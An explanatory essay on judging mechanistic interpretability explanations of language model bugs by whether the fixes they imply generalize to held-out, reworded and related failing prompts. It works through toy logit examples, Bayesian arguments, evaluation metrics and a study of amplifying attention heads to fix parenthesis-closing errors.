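# Generalizing fixes as a test of mechanistic explanations of language model bugs

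## What is a mechanistic explanation of a bug, and how does a fix follow from it?

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A chatbot produces its answer by repeating this prediction many times. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the network's internal numbers, often billions of them. So when a trained model has a bug, meaning that it keeps making the same error on a describable class of inputs, there is no faulty line of code to look up. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the internal parts of such networks do. A mechanistic explanation of a bug is an account of which internal components cause the error and what each of them does.

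Mechanistic explanations of bugs are easier to produce than to check. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they cite several convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. One possible check is to derive a fix from the explanation and test whether it also works on failing inputs that nobody used to find the fix, without breaking what worked before. Deriving a fix this way depends on a few facts about how language models are built.

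### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's chatbots run on transformers, networks that first split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises it layer by layer. The current vector at each token position is called the residual stream.

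The layers only ever add to this stream, which is the main reason anyone can take the computation apart. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the sum out in full. In words:

final state = starting vector + everything the attention heads added + everything the MLPs added

An attention head carries information from one position to a later one. In "The capital of Australia is", information about "Australia" has to reach the word "is" before the model can predict the right city. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and consists of many neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the current state and, when active, adds its own vector to the stream. Roughly, heads move information between positions, while MLPs transform it and retrieve facts.

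The model converts its final state into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. Apart from a rescaling step, the conversion is linear, so the components' contributions to a given logit add together. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends tracking the logit difference, which is the right token's logit minus the wrong one's. Adding 2 to the right token's logit always raises this difference by 2, but it can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

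The rest of this section uses an example with invented numbers. A model wrongly completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". Head A adds 2 to the logit of "Canberra", head B adds 3 to the logit of "Sydney", and everything else in the model adds 5 to both. The logits are then 7 for "Canberra" and 8 for "Sydney", so the correct answer has a margin of −1. If these were the only two candidates, "Canberra" would have a probability of about 27%.

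### Finding the cause

In a real model, researchers aren't given those numbers, and they have to find heads A and B among hundreds or thousands of others. The crudest method is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see what changes. Researchers can set the component's output to zero, but Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, warn that the rest of the network may never have received a zero there in training, so the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the component. Substituting the component's average output is less disruptive, but it can also fail. If the real outputs lie around a circle, their average is at the center, where no real output falls.

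Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies an internal value from one run into the other. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, their model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they copy in the layer-20 state from the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the completion becomes "Paris". What the researcher can find depends on the choice of prompts. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, patching between prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre identifies the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the same sentence identifies the parts that represent the language.

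Copying a value from a working run into a broken one tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two attention heads is enough on its own to produce the behavior, restoring either one brings the behavior back, but disrupting only one has no effect.

The logit lens takes less computation than patching but gives weaker evidence. It applies the model's final conversion step to the state at an intermediate layer, which gives a provisional ranking of tokens. Rai and colleagues stress that the result is correlational. In the Eiffel Tower case, patching the state at one spot produced "Paris", but the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third at that same spot.

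The same decoding step also works on what a single head or MLP adds, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers as direct logit attribution. In the toy model it would return the 2 and the 3. Direct logit attribution misses indirect effects, such as a head that changes the answer only by changing what a later head does. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every component at once. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, while real patching needs a separate run for each component, so researchers tend to use attribution patching to shortlist components.

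Many researchers think single neurons mix unrelated concepts, so they train sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Researchers can then apply ablation, patching and attribution to features just as they do to attention heads.

### How much an explanation claims

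Two people can both "explain" the Sydney error and claim very different amounts. The difference shows in what each of them has to predict.

The weakest mechanistic explanation of a bug gives only a location, such as "head B causes the error." This implies only that interfering with head B changes the answer on prompts like those already tested, so it doesn't cover Turkey or Kazakhstan. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models that refuse harmful requests. If changing certain activations changes the refusal rate, that supports a claim about the tested conditions, but it does not establish that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also raises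 the worry that a located variable may exist only on the narrow set of inputs that researchers used to locate it.

A stronger explanation adds a function: head B promotes the best-known city of whatever country the prompt mentions. If this is right, the model should make the same kind of error for Turkey (Istanbul instead of Ankara) but not for France, whose capital is also its best-known city, and head B should help when the question asks for a famous city. These predictions give us many more ways to find out that the explanation is wrong, and functional descriptions often need such testing. For example, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model in whose data every doctor is male and there are no other men. A neuron that pushes the translation towards the masculine could be detecting "doctor" or "male". Both descriptions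 fit every example in the data, but the neuron would be a sign of bias only if it detects "doctor".

The most ambitious explanation describes every causal step from the input to the wrong answer. It covers which component identifies the country name, how that information reaches the last position, and why head B influences the answer more than head A. If the explanation is right, disrupting any of these steps should prevent the error. Replacing the internal state for "Australia" with the one for "Turkey" should make head B promote "Istanbul", and changing components that aren't part of the explanation should have little effect.

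Real explanations seldom meet this standard. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit (a set of components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behavior) typically explains 60–80% of behavioral variance. Lee and colleagues propose a less demanding standard for a refutable debugging claim: the component must remain the same across inputs, interventions on it must have predictable effects, and someone must state beforehand what would count as failure. They think many current interpretations don't meet even this standard.

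### From explanation to fix

A mechanism-based fix is a change to a model's activations or weights chosen because an explanation implies it will remove the error. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys more than 200 papers on such interventions and sorts the methods by what they change.

The simplest fixes change a component's output while the model runs. Multiplying the output by zero removes it, multiplying it by more than one amplifies it, and patching replaces it with an average or with a value from another run. Engineers use the same operations to diagnose a bug, but leave them in place when using them as a fix.

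Steering, in the broad sense, is any such shifting or rescaling of activations at run time. Its most common form adds a vector:

new state = old state + α × v

Here v is a direction in the model's internal space and α sets the strength. Researchers usually get v by averaging the internal states over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other, or by taking the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature.

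Other fixes change the weights, so the repair stays in the model and needs no extra code at run time. One method rewrites a particular MLP matrix so that it returns a different fact. Another fine-tunes only the located weights, which means continuing ordinary training on corrected examples with the other weights frozen. Fine-tuning relies least on the explanation, which determines only where the change happens, while the training examples determine what the weights there end up doing. A successful fix of this kind is therefore better evidence for the location than for any account of its function.

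The toy model has two obvious fixes. Removing head B leaves Canberra at 7 and lowers Sydney to 5. Doubling head A raises Canberra to 9, against Sydney's 8 (increasing head A by half would only produce a tie). Both fixes repair the Australian prompt, but other prompts give a reason to prefer one. The table shows the margin of the right answer over the wrong one, again using invented numbers and assuming that the rest of the model contributes equally to both answers.

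| Prompt (right / wrong answer) | Head A adds | Head B adds | Margin before | Head B removed | Head A doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia (Canberra / Sydney) | 2 to right | 3 to wrong | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Capital of Kazakhstan (Astana / Almaty) | 1 to right | 3 to wrong | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Best-known city in Australia (Sydney / Canberra) | 0.5 to wrong | 3 to right | +2.5 | −0.5 | +2 |
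| Capital of France (Paris / Lyon) | 2 to right | 3 to right | +5 | +2 | +7 |

Removing head B should fix the whole class of errors, including Kazakhstan, but it should also make the model fail the question it had answered correctly because of head B. Doubling head A keeps that answer correct, but it fixes an error only where twice A's push exceeds B's, so it should fail for countries whose capital head A promotes weakly. Someone who knew only where the fault was could have proposed removing head B, but could not have filled in the second and third rows.

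Heimersheim and Nanda mention several studies that found attention heads like head B, which consistently hurt performance, so that disrupting them improves it. The toy is unrealistic in that its heads act independently. Real models sometimes contain backup heads, which take over when another head drops out, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which the backup replaced about 0.7 of the lost contribution. If a backup for head B did the same, it would add 2.1 to "Sydney", the margin after removal would be 2 − 2.1 = −0.1, and the model would still give the wrong answer, even though the explanation of head B was correct but incomplete. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that a causally validated mechanism does not guarantee control over the behavior.

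### Bugs without an answer key

The cause of the Sydney error is stipulated. Researchers can also know the correct explanation for a real network, component by component, if they compile a simple program into its weights, as Sharkey and colleagues describe. But these networks are small and artificial.

For larger models, researchers usually substitute a model organism, a language model deliberately trained to misbehave in a chosen way. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained in three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. Researchers can check part of an explanation this way, because they know what they trained in and with which data, but not which heads and neurons produce it.

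Tests on models with planted quirks may overstate how well interpretability tools work. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 such models with seven training methods and tuned them so that the quirk appeared about equally often within each family, but the tools' success still varied widely with the training method. The tools often did worse when the team mixed the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how real flaws arise, than when the team added it afterwards. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted demographic biases in clinical reasoning and likewise concluded that the training method affects what one can infer about an interpretability technique.

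When a bug comes from ordinary training, no one chose it or can point to the texts that produced it, and it may well have several causes at once. An explanation of it can be checked only against the model's behavior, and behavior on a narrow set of prompts usually fits more than one explanation. For example, "head B promotes the best-known city of any country" and "head B promotes Sydney after Australia" both imply that removing head B fixes the prompts about Australia's capital, so testing more of those prompts can't distinguish them. The first explanation also predicts that removing head B will change "Istanbul" to "Ankara" on prompts about Turkey's capital, while the second does not.

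## What must a fix do to pass the test, and why would passing support the explanation?

If head B promotes the best-known city of any country, removing it should also fix errors that don't involve capitals. For example, if the model completes "The largest city in Brazil is" with "Rio de Janeiro", even though São Paulo is much larger, head B may be the cause.

The explanation also predicts that the fix will cause new errors. As in the toy model, a real model without head B should start to fail on questions about best-known cities. If it didn't, the fix would be better than expected, but that would be evidence against the explanation. A fix passes as a repair if it removes errors and breaks little, whereas the explanation passes if the fix changes the answers it implies should change, for better or worse, and leaves the rest alone.

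### Why repairing the source cases proves little

The source cases are the failing inputs from which researchers derived the explanation and the fix. Repairing them supports the explanation only to the extent that a wrong explanation would have been less likely to manage it. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

belief after a success = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × w)

Let p be the probability, before the test, that the explanation is right. The chance of success is r if the explanation is right and w if it is wrong. The numbers below are illustrative and assume p = 0.3.

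| Test | r | w | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source cases | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| A predicted related error | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.09 |

If the fix works on the source cases, the probability that the explanation is correct becomes 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 0.39. If it works on the related error, the probability becomes 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 0.77. Success on the source cases multiplies the odds by only 1.5, while success on the related error multiplies them by 8. But failure on the source cases lowers the odds almost as much as failure on the related error, so the source cases are worth running as an easy way to discard bad explanations.

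A figure of 0.6 is probably not too generous to wrong explanations, given how many ways they have to succeed. If the model only narrowly prefers the wrong answer, almost any disturbance can switch it to the right one. Trying many fixes makes an accidental success more likely. If removing an irrelevant head has a 10% chance of repairing the source cases, a researcher who tries 20 such heads has an 88% chance of finding at least one that repairs them, assuming the chances are independent. Edits in many different parts of a network may also produce the same change in behavior. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the success of edits to stored facts was essentially unrelated to where a standard localization method had placed those facts. The paper points out that a successful edit at the suggested location doesn't show whether an edit elsewhere would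 have done as well.

Many different explanations can also fit the same behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behavior perfectly. Each circuit could be validly interpreted as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median count from 38 to 910,000.

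XOR is an extreme case because, apart from added noise, it has only four possible inputs, which leaves no unseen cases on which the explanations could disagree. A language model accepts an enormous variety of prompts, so researchers have far more chances to tell rival explanations apart. Even then, more than one explanation may survive. When Méloux and colleagues tested two different algorithms by intervening on the network's internal states, both matched the network perfectly.

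This is also why the value of w for a related error deserves suspicion: it is low only if the rival explanations don't predict the same repair. For example, if a rival explanation is that removing head B makes the model less likely to name any famous city, removing it could repair the Brazilian error too. With w = 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same success would raise belief from 0.3 to just 0.41.

### Patches that overfit their tests

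Software engineers ran into this problem before interpretability researchers did. An automated program repair tool takes a buggy program and a set of tests, then searches for an edit that makes every test pass. The resulting patch may work on few inputs beyond those tests.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured how often this happens on 998 buggy versions of six small programs that students wrote for an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the specification, and the researchers generated most of the other automatically from a correct solution. The researchers gave two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, only the instructor's tests. The tools' patches passed all of these tests by definition, but the median patch from either tool passed only 75.0% of the held-out tests. When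 a program passed most of its tests before repair, the tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

Patches generalized better when the tools had a larger share of the tests to work from. They also did much better when the tools worked from the instructor's tests and the patches were evaluated on the generated ones than when the two sets were swapped. By analogy, a fix for a language model bug should generalize better if its source cases are varied failing prompts that someone chose to cover the whole bug, rather than hundreds that a script produced from one template. Trimming the patches to the smallest edit that still passed didn't reduce overfitting, so a small fix won't necessarily generalize.

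These tools deleted code or copied it from elsewhere in the program until the tests passed, without using any explanation of the bug. A fix derived from an explanation may be safer, but Le, Thung and colleagues later found overfitting in semantics-based repair too, which relies on symbolic analysis of the program as well as trial and error. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own code.

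The comparison makes language models look easier to test than they are. Smith and colleagues worked with programs whose reference versions had at most 24 lines, and they had a written specification and two thorough sets of tests. Nobody has a full specification of what a language model should do, so somebody has to decide which held-out prompts count as instances of the bug.

### Explanations that hold under intervention

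The philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation helps show why breadth should count. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) presents it, an explanation must let us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" about how the outcome would change if someone intervened on the cause. A causal generalization is invariant over the range of interventions for which it remains correct.

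Hooke's law, for example, states that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched. It holds for moderate stretches and fails when the spring breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a much wider range of masses and distances. Invariance therefore comes in degrees, and more invariant generalizations usually let us answer more what-if questions. They may also hold when background conditions change. The link between smoking and lung cancer persists among people with different diets, and the link between head B and the wrong city should likewise persist when the prompt is worded differently.

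By this standard, the claim about the best-known city of any country is a better explanation than "removing head B turns Sydney into Canberra" because we can use it to answer more what-if questions.

Woodward doesn't count every kind of breadth as depth. Joining Galileo's law of falling bodies to Boyle's law of gases would give a law that covers more systems than either alone, but we would learn nothing new about what the pressure of a gas depends on. Similarly, a team could remove head B to repair the capital errors and rescale another head to repair arithmetic errors. Together the two changes would repair two classes of error, but neither success would support the explanation of the other class. Repairing a related error is good evidence only when the same claim about the same component implies that the fix will repair it.

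Several recent papers propose judging interpretability by what interventions achieve, though for different reasons. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on practical use. It proposes comparing an intervention with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, and checking whether the intervention acts through the right components, generalizes, and leaves unrelated behavior intact. The paper acknowledges an objection from the researcher David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven work because nobody knows yet which techniques will prove useful. It responds that usefulness should be used to evaluate research but not required of every paper.

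Their idea of generalization is broader than a bug explanation needs, because it includes transfer between models of different sizes and architectures. An explanation of why one model says "Sydney" can be correct even if another model makes the same error through different components, so a failed transfer between models wouldn't refute it.

Lee and colleagues are more concerned with whether the explanation is true. They complain that interventions often affect several behaviors, and that several features can appear to control the same behavior. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that steering may "only suppress visible symptoms" while the underlying computation continues unchanged. Testing a fix on more of the source cases would reveal little of this, so different kinds of prompts are needed to detect these problems.

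### Test sets, from easy to hard

The test sets below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest for a fix to pass. A fix must correct the model's behavior on the first three and leave it unchanged on the last two.

| Test set | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases, same template | "The capital of Turkey is" | Wrong answer becomes right |
| Rewordings | "The Turkish government has its seat in" | Wrong answer becomes right |
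| Related error class | "The largest city in Brazil is" | Wrong answer becomes right |
| Near neighbors | "The capital of France is" | Right answer stays right |
| Unrelated abilities | Arithmetic, grammar, programming | Right answers stay right |

Testing on held-out cases from the same template catches a fix that depends on particular words, such as one that merely suppresses "Sydney". The cases count as held-out only if nobody used them to tune the fix, including to choose a steering strength. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for localization methods, therefore provides separate data for finding components and for adjusting the method. It also has a public test set and a private one that users never see. For a task about who receives an object in a sentence, the private set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data.

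A fix can pass all of this and still depend on the sentence pattern. An explanation based only on prompts that end in "is" may describe something that happens only in those prompts. Testing the fix on reworded prompts checks for this. *MIB* phrases each of its arithmetic problems in six ways, and the CounterFact dataset, from Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, also puts irrelevant text in front of the paraphrase.

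Anyone who has seen the bug could write more prompts about capitals without an explanation, but they would be unlikely to think of testing Brazil's largest city without the idea that head B promotes famous places. Wrong explanations are unlikely to pass on a related error class like this one, mainly because the test is chosen using the explanation. The related errors also help distinguish between fixes that look equally good on capitals. For example, doubling head A, which promotes capitals, might repair many of the original errors, but it would push the Brazilian answer towards Brasília instead of São Paulo.

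Near neighbors should be prompts that closely resemble the failing ones but don't trigger the fault. A crude fix that discourages the model from naming any famous city could do well on all three repair sets, but it might also stop the model from answering "Paris" when that is correct. Unrelated abilities are even harder to protect, mostly because there are so many. A component that looks specialized on 50 geography prompts may also contribute to French grammar in a way nobody thought to check.

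A complementary check changes the source cases instead of the test cases. *Certified Circuits* (2026) examines whether a circuit captures the intended concept or overfits accidental features of the dataset used to discover it. It looks for circuits whose structure stays the same when that dataset changes within set limits. If replacing a few source prompts removes head B from the explanation, there is little point in testing the Brazil case.

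### Why the scope comes first

Before running the test, researchers need to write down which prompts count as instances of the bug, which other errors share its cause, what should remain unchanged, and what threshold counts as success. Otherwise they can change these criteria afterward to fit whatever the fix repairs.

A successful fix is weaker evidence for an explanation if the researcher chooses which result to report after seeing them all. Suppose a researcher tests a fix on five plausible classes of related error but reports only a class that it repairs. If the explanation is wrong, the fix has a 10% chance of working in each class, so its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, if the classes are independent. If the explanation is right, the fix is almost certain to work somewhere. By Bayes' rule, the reported success should then raise belief in the explanation from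 0.3 to about 0.51, rather than to the 0.77 justified by success in a single preselected class. Reporting all five results or naming one class in advance would avoid the problem.

Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether a successful prediction supports a hypothesis more strongly than a fit to facts already known. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts the dispute. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that hypotheses proposed before the data tend to have other support, and that this support, rather than the timing, makes them more credible. Colin Howson gave the example of someone who draws many tickets from an urn, with replacement, and uses the sample to estimate the share of black tickets. The sample supports the estimate very well even though the estimate was derived from it.

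Patrick Maher's thought experiment supports the opposite view. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts heads for the next flip. Another correctly predicts all 99 flips in advance, then also predicts heads. Most people would trust the second person more about flip 100 because, Maher argues, 99 correct predictions are evidence of a reliable method.

Declaring the scope makes sense on either view. Howson's urn example works because we already trust the model of random draws and have only one number left to estimate. Explaining a language model bug involves many more choices, including the component, its function and the boundary of the bug, so it is much easier to fit an explanation to a coincidence. Even if Keynes is right that the date of a prediction adds no support, writing down the scope keeps researchers from changing those choices after they see the results.

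An explanation that covers only a narrow set of prompts, such as Australian ones, can pass the test easily, but passing supports it only for those prompts.

### The measures

Five quantities cover most of what a reader needs to know about a fix:

- repair rate = wrong answers that the fix makes right ÷ all previously wrong answers
- disruption rate = right answers that the fix makes wrong ÷ all previously right answers
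- net gain = (answers repaired − answers broken) ÷ all answers
- generalization ratio = repair rate on new cases ÷ repair rate on source cases
- placebo margin = repair rate of the fix − repair rate of a placebo

Net gain is simply the change in accuracy, and it depends heavily on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is the original accuracy, R the repair rate and D the disruption rate, then:

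net gain = (1 − a) × R − a × D

A fix with a repair rate of 75% and a disruption rate of 4% would lower accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points on questions that the model already answered with 98% accuracy, because there are few errors to repair and many right answers to break. A fix lowers accuracy whenever the model's original accuracy is above R / (R + D), where R is the repair rate and D is the disruption rate. For this fix, that threshold is about 95%.

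The generalization ratio is a fix's success rate on new cases divided by its success rate on the source cases. It can mislead when the fix rarely worked on the source cases. For example, a fix that repairs 10% of the source cases and 10% of the new ones has a perfect ratio of 1.

A placebo intervention makes the same kind and size of change as the fix, but to randomly chosen components. If the fix removes an attention head, the placebo removes a random head, preferably from the same layer and with a similarly large output. For a steering vector, the placebo is a random direction of the same length. If the fix fine-tunes the located weights, researchers can fine-tune an equal number of weights elsewhere on the same examples. The located weights may well have only a small advantage in that last comparison, since training can often correct an error from many places, but anyone who claims that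 the location matters needs to know how large the advantage is.

Placebos repair some errors because the model scores the right and wrong answers almost equally. If it favors the wrong city by a logit difference of 0.1, removing almost any head has a fair chance of reversing the order. Subtracting the placebo's repair rate corrects for this, but beating a random head is still a weak test. Orgad and colleagues also ask whether the proposed component explains the behavior better than alternatives do. In the toy model, that would mean comparing the effect of removing head B with that of doubling head A.

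Research on editing facts in language models has its own measures, which use probabilities instead of counting right and wrong answers. In CounterFact, the edit gives the model a false fact, and the target is the new false answer. Hase and colleagues scale the scores so that 1 is the best result:

- rewrite score = (target probability after − before) ÷ (1 − before), on the edited prompt
- paraphrase score = the same calculation, averaged over paraphrases of that prompt
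- neighborhood score = 1 − |after − before| ÷ (0.5 + |before − 0.5|), on prompts about similar subjects

If the edited prompt is about which country Paris is in, a neighboring prompt might be about which country Marseille is in. The edit should not make the false answer more likely for the neighboring prompt. For a bug fix, the target in the first two scores is the correct answer.

In the toy model with only two candidate answers, removing head B raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.27 to 0.88. The rewrite score is (0.88 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 0.84. If the probability of "Canberra" on a reworded prompt rises from 0.30 to 0.72, the paraphrase score is 0.60. On the French prompt, the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.993 to 0.881, for a neighborhood score of about 0.89. "Paris" is still the more likely answer, so counting correct answers would miss this drop.

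### A worked example

Suppose a team finds a head like head B in a real model and removes it. To get enough prompts, the team extends the claim from countries to US states, where the model makes the same kind of mistake (it says Florida's capital is Miami instead of Tallahassee). As a placebo, the team removes 99 randomly chosen heads, one at a time, and averages the results. Before testing, it declares that the explanation fails unless the fix beats the placebo by at least 20 percentage points on the related errors. All the numbers are invented, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

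| Test set | Result | Rate | Placebo rate | Margin (points) | Ratio to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source cases | 18 of 20 repaired | 90% (70–97) | 10% | 80 | |
| Held-out cases | 30 of 40 repaired | 75% (60–86) | 10% | 65 | 0.83 |
| Rewordings | 26 of 40 repaired | 65% (50–78) | 12% | 53 | 0.72 |
| Related errors (largest city) | 15 of 30 repaired | 50% (33–67) | 10% | 40 | 0.56 |
| Near neighbors | 4 of 100 broken | 4% (2–10) | 1% | 3 | |
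| Unrelated abilities | 12 of 1,000 broken | 1.2% (0.7–2.1) | 0.3% | 0.9 | |
| Best-known city questions | 24 of 30 broken | 80% (63–90) | 5% | 75 | |

The result on the related errors meets the declared threshold. If we treat the placebo average as exact, the margin of 40 points has an interval of about 23 to 57. None of the 99 random heads repairs 15 or more of these errors. If head B were no different from the others, it would have had a 1 in 100 chance of coming first.

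The ratio of 0.83 for held-out cases in the table has an interval of about 0.66 to 1.05, so the fix may work just as well on them as on the source cases. For the related errors, the interval is about 0.38 to 0.82, so a real drop is likely. The explanation probably covers only part of what goes wrong when the model names a largest city.

The held-out cases and near neighbors together make up 140 questions about capitals. The fix raises accuracy on them from 71% to 90%, a net gain of about 19 points (14–23). The size of this gain depends on the team's decision to include so many failing prompts. If users mostly ask about Paris and Tokyo, the same fix could make the model less accurate for them.

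The last row shows that removing head B broke 80% of the questions about best-known cities, compared with 5% for the average placebo. This damage makes the fix unfit to ship as it stands, but it supports the explanation because the team had predicted that these questions would break. Many rival explanations would have failed this test, including the claim that head B merely interferes with the retrieval of capitals.

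The intervals are valid only if each prompt is an independent draw, which is often untrue. Five rewordings of a question about Turkey are closer to one observation than to five, so a team that writes 200 prompts about 40 places should calculate its uncertainty from the 40 places. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that the input and the intervention completely determine the output of its example network. Chance enters only through the sampling of inputs and interventions, so a confidence interval applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the tested ones.

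A team that checks its results after every ten prompts and stops when they look good will report successes too often, even if every individual interval is correct. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* proposes "anytime-valid" evaluation, which uses statistics that remain valid however often researchers look and whenever they stop. The simpler remedy is to choose the number of prompts in advance, along with the scope.

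## Do fixes carry over to unseen cases and new wordings?

In some experiments, fixes derived from a model's internals have repaired nearly every held-out case that shared a template with the source cases. Fixes carry over less reliably to new wordings. In the most direct test so far, the same kind of fix removed about 10% of the errors on reworded inputs in one case and about 90% in another, with no obvious way to predict the result.

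Most of the evidence on this question comes from two studies. One study's fix amplifies attention heads that already favor the right answer, and the other's switches off parts of the MLPs that seem to interfere with that answer.

### Amplifying heads that have the right answer

A model that continues the code `print(str(str(245` has to close three parentheses. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) investigates why seven open models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, make mistakes on this simple task. Each model has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so it can close them all by choosing the right token. All seven models almost always closed one or two parentheses correctly. When the code needed four, accuracy was 0% for the four GPT-2 models, 1% for Llama2-7b, 83% for Pythia-6.9b and 87% for CodeLlama-7b.

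Rai and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of individual attention heads and MLP neurons to see which of the four tokens each one favored. Most of the accurate components were accurate for only one number of parentheses. They call the few that work more generally "sound mechanisms" and the unreliable rest "faulty mechanisms". Of CodeLlama-7b's 1,024 heads, 27 reached 70% accuracy for one number of parentheses, six did so for two, and only one did so for all four. That head favored the right token almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%. They propose that the models make errors when too many unreliable components outweigh the ones that favor the right token.

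Even good heads aren't selective. A component that promotes the token for three parentheses often also promotes the token for four, though less strongly. The team therefore also measured each component's recall (how often it promotes a token when that token is right) and precision (how often the token is right when the component promotes it). A small group had high recall, but hardly any had high precision.

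The resulting fix, RASTEER, ranks heads by how many of the four cases they handle, then by a score that combines precision and recall. It multiplies the top heads' outputs by a factor between 1.1 and 2, using the same heads for every prompt. In the toy model of the Sydney error, this would be like doubling head A's output instead of removing head B.

Rai and colleagues tested the fix on 150 held-out prompts for each number of parentheses. Amplifying ten attention heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. With 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100% on every version of the task, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Amplifying MLP neurons instead had little or no effect, particularly in the smaller models.

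The held-out prompts use the training template and differ from the training prompts only in a three-digit number, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. It shows, as expected, that the fix doesn't depend on particular numbers, but not whether the fix would work with a different function name or a longer program. According to the paper, synthetic data may also have exaggerated the effect.

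The paper's baseline gives stronger evidence of generalization. Rai and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching, which required prompts that the model answered correctly. GPT-2 XL never closed three or four parentheses correctly, so its patching results came only from prompts with one or two. Amplifying the heads found this way still repaired the cases with three or four, about as well as RASTEER did. These heads therefore seem to do something that also applies to more parentheses than appeared in the prompts used to find them.

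In the smaller GPT-2 models, the heads found by patching didn't help with four parentheses, and amplifying more of them could reduce accuracy. To find out why, the team amplified the ten heads that had repaired GPT-2 Medium along with five more that patching had identified at earlier positions in the prompt. Accuracy fell from about 100% to 4%. The extra heads contribute to the task only through later components, and amplifying them apparently disturbs those components. So even if a head matters for a task, amplifying it may not help.

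### Two sets of heads, one repair

In Pythia-6.9b, RASTEER and patching selected mostly different heads. Amplifying only the one head both selected had no effect. When Rai and colleagues excluded that head, two non-overlapping sets of four heads remained, and amplifying either set raised accuracy to about 100%.

If someone had found only one of these sets, its success would have looked like good evidence that those four heads are the mechanism for closing parentheses. But the other set passes the same test. The results still fit the looser claim that many components carry the right answer and that strengthening enough of them makes the model produce it. This claim practically predicts that different selections will work, so the redundancy supports it but also makes it harder to refute.

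Pythia was also an easy case because it already closed four parentheses correctly 83% of the time. Only about 25 of the 150 test prompts needed repair, and the wrong token may have had only a small lead on those. Amplifying random heads would be the natural check, but Rai and colleagues instead compared RASTEER with heads found by patching. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which studies how cues in a prompt sway a model's answer, reports that patching random sets of eight heads gave average recovery scores of only 0.02 to 0.05. But patching differs from amplification, so this result doesn't show whether amplifying random heads would fix Pythia's errors.

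RASTEER also tests only half of its explanation, because it strengthens the sound heads and leaves the faulty ones alone. Strengthening a correct signal should help regardless of why it was losing. The explanation also doesn't account for GPT-2 Small, where the fix failed on four parentheses. Like GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Small has one head that is accurate on this case, and the two models' top heads have similar scores. Rai and colleagues attribute the difference to "an unexplored factor".

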